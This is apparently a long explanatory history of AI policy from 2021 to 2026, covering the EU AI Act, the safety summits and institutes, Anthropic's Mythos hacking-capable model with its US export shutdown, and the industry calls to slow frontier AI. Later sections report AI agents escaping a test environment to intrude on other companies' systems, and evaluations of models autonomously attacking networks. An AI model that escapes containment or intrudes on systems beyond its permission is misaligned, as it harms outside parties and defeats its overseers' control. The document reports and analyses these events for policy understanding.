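The European Union was already working on a broader law. In April 2021, the European Commission had proposed an AI Act that would regulate AI by its use, banning a few practices and setting strict rules for risky ones such as screening job applicants. Chatbots did not fit this scheme well because the same chatbot can write a poem, a contract or a fraudulent email. Member governments had begun to discuss general-purpose AI before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT's success made the subject urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for specific duties on the makers of large models.

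In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected, wanting companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, partly to protect young European firms such as France's Mistral. The compromise of December 2023 kept binding rules. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the maker must test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025. Three months later the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules on risky uses, which industry had called a burden on competitiveness.

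### The letters of March and May 2023

OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a pause if they refused. No leading laboratory paused, although more than 30,000 people signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and Elon Musk, who had founded an AI company that month.

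In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Unlike the March letter, it contained no specific request. In 1974 Paul Berg and his colleagues had asked for a pause in their own experiments. Most of the people who asked for a pause in 2023 were not training large models. The heads of the three companies, which were training them, signed only the May statement, which did not call for them to stop.

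The letters probably had more effect on governments than on laboratories. That May, Altman told the US Senate that a government agency should license the most powerful models. (Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.) Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met the heads of the three companies the week before the second letter appeared, and in June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

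### What the Bletchley Declaration promised

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers had worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories resolved to do four things:

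1. Work together through existing international bodies to make AI safe and beneficial.
2. Cooperate more closely on the risks of frontier AI, bring in more countries, and "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on those risks.
3. Support an international network of research on the safety of frontier AI.
4. Keep up a global dialogue and continue their research.

They also set an agenda of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks while each country made its own policies, which "may differ based on national circumstances". The declaration placed a strong responsibility for safety on developers and encouraged them to be open about their plans. The only date in it was for another meeting in 2024. It set no limit on any model and included no way to verify compliance, so a government could have kept all four promises while racing to build the world's most powerful model.

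Even so, the declaration made it easier for officials to talk about catastrophic risks without embarrassment. Yudkowsky had expected that no event would make it common knowledge that AGI was near. The governments did not say that it was, but each had now signed a statement acknowledging the danger and could see that the others had too.

China's signature mattered most because China had the strongest AI industry outside the United States, and no agreement to slow AI development could work without it. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, had urged him to withdraw the invitation. China's vice-minister of science and technology still attended, and China accepted the same description of the hazard as the United States did. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with leading companies to work together on testing new models before release. The United States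 and China were also still competing to build AI, and two weeks before the summit the United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips for China.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies made more specific promises than governments did. Sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit. Each company would state in its framework what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies set the levels themselves, and no outsider could enforce them. China did not sign the governments' statements.

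At the third summit, held in France in February 2025, the focus shifted from safety to investment and adoption, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. More than a thousand people attended, compared with a cap of 100 at Bletchley, and President Macron announced investments of over €109 billion. Many of the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks had done so, but none presented one at the event. According to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the final statement was signed by the European Union, the African Union Commission and 58 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain.

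The Paris statement that the United States and Britain refused to sign was mostly about access, jobs and the environment, so their refusals were weak evidence of a retreat from Bletchley. It praised the earlier summits' work on safety and added almost nothing to it. A British spokesperson complained that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions of national security. Another said that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", as the Irish Examiner reported in *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. The American government reportedly disliked the references to multilateralism, diversity and the environment. In his speech, Vice President Vance attacked European regulation and warned other countries against working with China. He spoke three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, but his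 party had campaigned against AI regulation well before that.

The United States did sign in New Delhi in February 2026. The text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 87 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Britain. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". The summit admitted about 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) calls it more of a trade show than a policy conference, and attributes the shift away from safety partly to poorer countries' fear of being shut out of AI. That fear is reasonable, and a summit that ignored it would have had few African or Asian signatures. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the delegates that the United States totally rejected "global governance of AI". Brookings suggests that Washington may still accept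 non-binding cooperation.

Switzerland will host the next summit in June 2027 and has made the safe use of AI one of its two priorities, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027* (2026).

### The safety institutes

Bletchley's most durable results were a report and some new government offices. Bengio has led two editions of the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the research on what AI can do and what could go wrong. He presented the second in New Delhi, although the summit declaration there left out AI safety.

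Britain opened the first AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same week. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union formed a network of such institutes, without China. The institutes test models and develop testing methods, and Britain's also hires researchers whom a ministry could not normally attract. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release.

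Most of these bodies survived by changing their names and some of their work. Britain's became the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The centre's work was also to include looking for hidden flaws in foreign models, and that September it published an unfavourable evaluation of DeepSeek's. The United States stayed in the bodies' international network, which dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The network's members still met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first joint guidance for outside testers, as the AI Security Institute reported in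 *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers matters such as choosing tests and making results comparable.

The British institute's access to models was less secure than the institute itself. Anthropic gave nobody outside the United States early access to Mythos 5.1, which it launched on 1 September 2026. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British testers until American agencies had finished their own reviews. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior American official as explaining that "they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that testing was under way. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology had to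 be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

### How much was the coordination worth?

Governments agreed the Bletchley Declaration eleven months after ChatGPT's release, without an accident to prompt them, and China, the main rival of the United States in AI, joined it. The Outer Space Treaty took almost ten years after Sputnik, but it was binding and the declaration was not. Governments also agreed quickly after Chernobyl and after Dolly, when their promises required little of them. The speed at Bletchley is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a demanding limit as quickly.

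Most of the binding rules that followed ChatGPT came from outside the AI summits. The European Union amended a bill it already had. China issued rules for public chatbots in July 2023. In September 2024 the United States, Britain and the European Union signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, but negotiations had begun before ChatGPT, and the treaty exempts national security.

National advantage was at stake from the beginning. The American chip controls came before Bletchley, and France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules on large models within weeks of signing the declaration. The more pessimistic reading, that governments abandoned the declarations once national advantage was at stake, is therefore slightly wrong about the order of events. It is also hard to name a promise that anyone broke, because the promises were so loose. The subject of the meetings did change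 between 2023 and 2026, partly because of domestic politics. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office, before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek.

The September 2026 dispute over testing is better evidence for the pessimists, because early access to a frontier model had by then become valuable for national security, and the United States put its own review first. It restored British access within three weeks, so the cooperation was strained but survived, though it had always depended on the goodwill of American companies and their government. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but as of November 2026 the institute still had no legal power to demand access to them for testing.

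## The Claude Mythos announcement and the US shutdown order, April to July 2026

The closest real case to the disclosure of a powerful AI began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. OpenAI had been similarly cautious about GPT-2 in 2019, but GPT-2 could only write text, while Mythos Preview could find ways to break into computers. Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a successor to everyone, with safeguards. Three days later, a US government order led the company to take the successor offline.

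### What Anthropic announced

Most software contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. Until recently, only skilled people could find these flaws and write the code to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, nearly all of them without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, for 16 years. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw.

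The announcement disclosed both a capability and a hazard. Anthropic wrote that other developers, some perhaps less careful, would soon have similar models, and that the damage to economies, public safety and national security could be severe. It also wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead" in AI. An official in Beijing could have read the announcement as a warning or as a reason to catch up.

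Anthropic released the model in stages through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. The programme had eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

Outsiders could not check most of the flaws, because describing one before a fix exists would help attackers. For many of them, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text of the flaw's description. The hash does not reveal the text, but once Anthropic publishes the full description, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had already written it in April.

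### How Washington reacted

Anthropic briefed senior American officials before the announcement, although it was in a dispute with them. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. In February Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and President Trump told the government to "immediately cease" using its technology. Anthropic was fighting these measures in court.

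On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting about the risks of Mythos and similar models, according to a Reuters story in Virginia Business, *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). Most of the bankers were already in Washington for other meetings. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The meeting is good evidence that officials took the warning seriously, since Bessent had no obvious reason to promote a company that his own government was boycotting.

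On 17 April, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, met officials at the White House, which called the talks "productive and constructive". Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, two months after telling its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got around the limits on access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and used it regularly afterwards. The report relied on one unnamed person and on documents. Anthropic said it was investigating.

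At the end of April the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which roughly 50 already had. According to an AFP report in The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), officials were worried about security and also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the new users without slowing the government's own use. The worry about computing power came from the government's reluctance to share something scarce and useful, not from any danger the model posed.

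On 2 June, after several weeks of talks with the government, Anthropic announced an expansion about twice as large as the one the White House had opposed. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the expansion at about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including many in the power, water and healthcare sectors. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access.

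### What Britain could test and the European Union could not

Britain's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* about a week after the announcement. In the simpler of the evaluation's two kinds of exercise, a model has to break into a system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of these tasks at the expert level. No model could complete any expert-level task of this kind before April 2025.

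The harder exercise simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to finish. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. But nobody was defending the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say that the model could succeed against well-defended systems.

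The European Union spent the same months asking for access to Mythos. In May, OpenAI offered the EU its own new model for defensive work. By then the European Commission had held only "like four or five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told The Parliament Magazine (*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier then noted that the Commission's AI Office would gain enforcement powers in August and said the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

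In late May, Commission officials went to San Francisco to ask for access in person. Anthropic's position was that it needed clearance from Washington before it could give a foreign government access (Quartz, 2026). On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Project Glasswing. A month later, the Commission confirmed in a statement that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex, *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access*, 2026).

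Britain had no legal right to the model but published results within about a week, while the EU, which had the most detailed AI law in the world, was still waiting in July. Britain had spent more than two years building an institute that companies found useful to work with, and Washington trusted the British government with the results. These advantages seem to have mattered more than legal powers in the first few months after the disclosure, at least while the EU's powers had not yet taken effect.

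Germany decided on 8 June to create its own AI Security Institute. LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026) connects the decision to a commitment Germany made at the Seoul summit in 2024, so the Mythos announcement may not have prompted it.

### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, came with smaller AI systems that detected requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to a weaker model. Mythos 5, the version for Project Glasswing's partners, had fewer restrictions on security work. American and British government testers had helped to examine Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Many users complained that the safeguards made Fable 5 refuse too many harmless requests.

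The release lasted three days. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, much as the 1946 McMahon Act had cut off British scientists who helped build the atomic bomb. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

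The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. It did not publish the letter containing the order. According to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the letter required export licences before any foreign person could use the models and reportedly relied on a 2018 export law and on rules meant to keep technology from foreign military intelligence.

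Anthropic complied with the order and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It had reviewed what it believed to be the evidence and thought it minor, because other models on public sale could do the same. It argued that no developer could release a new model if the government applied this standard to everyone. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

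Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, but it had some outside support. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, thought the information at issue was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. However, Anthropic had spent two months telling officials that these abilities could do enormous damage in the wrong hands. An official who believed that might reasonably have stopped the release before examining the evidence.

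The earlier quarrel makes the government's motives hard to judge. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, published the day after the order, Transformer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, and that Amodei resisted.

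### Which model came back, and for whom

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved Mythos 5 on 26 June for a set of American organisations, which Bove counts as more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the export controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Anthropic was still working with the government on when its remaining partners could have Mythos 5. Bove's claim that both models were available again to their respective users, as before the order, was therefore true only of Fable 5.

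| Who | Before the order of 12 June | On 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| The public, worldwide | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| American organisations with government approval | Mythos 5, if they were in Project Glasswing | Mythos 5 |
| Other Glasswing partners, American and foreign | Mythos 5, once admitted | Fable 5 only, while awaiting approval for Mythos 5 |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | An invitation to use Mythos | The same invitation, but no access |

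The public went without Fable 5 for nineteen days. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards alongside the models' release, perhaps in return for it. It also promised to let the government test new models before wide release if they improved on earlier models' abilities in areas relevant to national security, to assign staff and computing power to the work, and to report serious weaknesses quickly. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

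The government therefore still influenced who could use Mythos 5 after export controls ended. Anthropic was still asking officials before adding partners, as it had in the spring, and foreign organisations were still behind American ones in getting access.

### A voluntary framework and a de facto licence

Ten days before the order against Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that seemed to rule out any such action. Support had grown in Washington after Mythos for checking models before release, and Hassett suggested vetting them "just like an FDA drug". In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier draft of the executive order hours before it was due to take place, because of concerns that it could slow American companies in competing with China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

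The version he signed on 2 June appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with these parts:

1. The government develops a classified test of how well AI models can hack. Using it, the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
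2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building will qualify.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get the model early.

All of this is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public might wait much longer.

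In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner argues that the result is a licence anyway. His main evidence is what happened to OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were. Altman called it "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen the government shut down a competitor's product by sending a letter.

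The Center for American Progress is a liberal think tank openly hostile to Trump. Its darkest scenarios are speculation, such as one in which the Republican Party gets a new model before an election and the Democrats do not. Conner concedes that another administration might have restricted Mythos too, and he wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict models, with oversight by the courts. His description of events is hard to dispute. Within two weeks, two of the leading American developers had changed a release because the government wanted it, and neither had a published rule to consult.

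The Just Security article criticises the executive order for almost the opposite reason. It praises the planned test as a sound foundation for reviewing models, but argues that the administration weakened it by refusing to make the review binding. The two complaints are compatible, because companies can ignore a voluntary process if they think the government is bluffing, and companies the government dislikes cannot rely on it for protection.

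Secrecy made both problems worse. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that governments should review such models before release. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (2026), she notes that the government has long published the thresholds in its export rules, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping its own testing methods classified. She thinks it could do the same for AI. Developers would then know in advance whether a model needed a review, without revealing to spies how the review works.

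### The reaction abroad

The order showed other countries that they could lose access to an American model without notice. At a G7 summit lunch in June, President Macron told Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that a sudden American decision to "turn off the switch" would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them, according to the National Law Review.

Businesses could switch to Chinese models. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 these models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to many different models. Their share had grown over about eighteen months, mostly before the order, and low prices surely explain much of that growth. But because the leading Chinese models are open-weight, the US government cannot shut them down. In mid-June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which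 US government testers judged comparable to a US model about six months older. A month later Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead a major coding leaderboard, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

These releases weaken the case for controls on a finished model. Chip controls slow a rival that wants to train its own model, but cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 mainly delayed their use of the best product by some months and gave them a reason to buy from China. Controls on Mythos 5 make more sense, because an attacker with the best hacking tool can do a lot of damage in a few months.

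China may be preparing similar limits. A column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard describes reports that the Chinese commerce ministry had met with large technology companies to study whether and how to restrict exports of their most advanced models. Citing Reuters, it says officials also want to limit who can invest in such companies. Chinese legal scholars had already discussed a law that would let the government keep frontier models within the country or withhold them from the public. The column's account is second-hand, and the export restrictions it describes were only being studied. In July Moonshot was still promising to publish Kimi K3's weights.

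Cheap open models have spread Chinese technology around the world, so China would give up one of its main advantages if it stopped exports. The columnist therefore takes the reports as a hint of genuine concern about security. Another explanation is the security dilemma, in which Chinese officials had reason to wonder why they were giving their models away once Washington treated one as too valuable for foreigners to use. The reports have too little detail to settle which explanation is right, and some of the Chinese discussions began before the American order.

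Europe responded by trying to secure access in advance. In the summer the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which the head of its AI Office told IAPP includes a blueprint for organising access to models. The plan's effect will depend partly on US policy, and the American framework was still secret in October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) lists among the unknowns whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

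By the end of July, governments had not agreed on a common test or rule for releasing models like Mythos. The closest thing to an international arrangement was Project Glasswing's list of partners, which a private company drew up and the US government could veto.

### The charge of "doom marketing"

Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous. These critics could cite Mythos as an example, since having a model too powerful to release makes a company look impressive to investors. In May investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and by mid-June it had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

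The British test is the best evidence about the model's abilities, because the institute had no financial interest in the result. The programmer Simon Willison thought it supported Anthropic's claims (*Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, 2026), while the journalist Tom Quinn thought the question was still open, since the model had not faced a well-defended system. Quinn was right about the limits of the test, but most organisations are not especially well defended, and a model can do great harm without being able to break into the best-protected ones.

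In May the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. These results make it hard to argue that Anthropic made up the model's abilities.

Mythos was less exceptional than the first headlines suggested. The institute had estimated in February that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and by May both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had clearly beaten that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. Mythos still did better than GPT-5.5 in the tests, but the closeness of the two models supports Anthropic's warning that others would soon have similar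 ones.

The quick move to a public release is harder for Anthropic to explain. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that in under three months the company went from finding no existing safeguards good enough to selling a public version. The company's own posts make the change look even faster. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would need and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and called the safeguards robust enough. The engineers may have finished that week, or the first post may have been out of date when it appeared, but its readers would not have expected a release so soon.

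Anthropic's post of 2 June also comes closest to a reply, although it does not mention the charge. In it, Anthropic describes Mythos as part of a long trend it had been warning about, and predicts that many other developers will have similar models within 6 to 12 months. A company that only wanted to make its product look unique would be unlikely to publicize how soon competitors would match it. Anthropic adds that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the difficulty was now checking and fixing them all. That number comes from Anthropic and its partners, but the flaws Anthropic described in detail in April were real, and the software's maintainers had fixed them.

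Anthropic had commercial reasons to limit the release of Mythos Preview, in addition to the real danger the model posed. If officials were right that the company was short of computing power, it could not have served the whole public anyway. It also planned to charge partners for their use once the free credits ran out. The evidence for Anthropic's main claim about the model's abilities is much stronger than the evidence for any particular view of the company's motives.

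The Business Standard columnist called the June order excellent marketing for Anthropic because it suggested that the models really were formidable. But Bove noted that investors now had to consider that the government could switch off the company's products whenever it chose.

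## The call to slow AI development and the US-China talks, July to November 2026

Most of the fear about Mythos concerned people who might misuse it. In the summer of 2026, AI developers began to warn that they could lose control of their systems, no matter who was using them. This warning was a hazard disclosure, because a system that its maker cannot control threatens the maker too.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had noticed and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Outsiders also detected the Chernobyl accident before the people responsible announced it.

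Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Several outside experts told Fortune that the incident might have reached the level at which OpenAI's safety policy requires the company to pause development until it has better controls. OpenAI did not confirm this. It had set the level itself, and nobody else had the authority to decide whether the incident had reached it.

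### The July statement

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools.

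They worried mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of designing and training their successors. Each generation might then build the next faster than people could understand or control it. The statement did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, and were not seeking a pause.

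The signers continued the work they were warning about, unlike Paul Berg and his colleagues, who paused theirs in 1974. An AI company that stopped might not make anyone safer if its competitors continued.

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found three implicit claims in the signers' statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good way to handle the danger. They were uncertain about the danger but still wanted the government to prepare, with measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated. Their reading is sensible, because the option to slow down is worth having even for someone who doubts it will be necessary.

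By early August the statement had over 1,300 signers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, went further than the signers by calling for clear, mandatory rules for AI (Gottheimer 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

### Coxon's resignation

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". In another post he said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that many executives and senior researchers softened their language in the press "to sound sensible".

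Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the posts. X counted 170 million views of the resignation within a week.

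Coxon offered little new technical evidence, and in 2023 the heads of three AI companies had already signed a statement about the risk of extinction. But he described behaviour much like that of the students in the smoke-filled room, who were worried but tried to look calm. Katja Grace had expected a few people to accept the embarrassment of speaking first. Coxon did, and it meant losing his job. However, the number of views on X does not show how many people were persuaded. Smith, an economics writer, thought that neither sceptics nor China were properly frightened yet.

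### What Amodei asked for

That weekend, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI models' abilities to be improved more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build the next generation, and that the agents in OpenAI's July incident had shown what a badly controlled group could do. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

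Amodei thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought researchers could make good use of even an extra year or two. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. They would check how the company trains its models as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
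2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made that difficult.
3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He did not say what rate of progress would be slow enough, so a company could agree with him without knowing how much it would have to give up.

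Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted the United States and its allies to restrict sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, stop smuggling, and prevent the theft of models. He thought this could widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which would let American companies slow down without being overtaken. But if they slowed by more than their lead, he thought Chinese projects would pass them and seriously endanger national security.

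He also wanted to negotiate with China, and described four levels of agreement, from easiest to hardest. The first was a ban on certain dangerous uses, such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The second was testing models for acute risks and creating a global standards body. The third was a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth was a broad slowdown or pause. He thought an agreement should either have strong verification or be narrow enough that a country that cheated would not gain a decisive military advantage.

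*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, points out that Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing. The imbalance recalls the Baruch Plan, which asked the Soviets to open their territory to inspection while the United States kept its bombs. Amodei would argue that the American lead is what makes a slowdown possible. That is a good reason for Americans to accept his plan, but it gives China very little reason to do so.

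The agreements that would do the most are also the hardest to verify. The 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground explosions because the two sides could not reliably detect them from a distance, whereas they could detect explosions in the atmosphere. Amodei's model for a speed limit was the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped missiles that satellites could count. Satellites cannot measure how fast AI is improving itself inside a data centre. Evaluators inside the companies might be able to, but China would have to admit them too.

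### What the other companies agreed to

Altman agreed with Amodei about pacing and said OpenAI would also give outside evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal too. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that all of this happened within 24 hours. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan.

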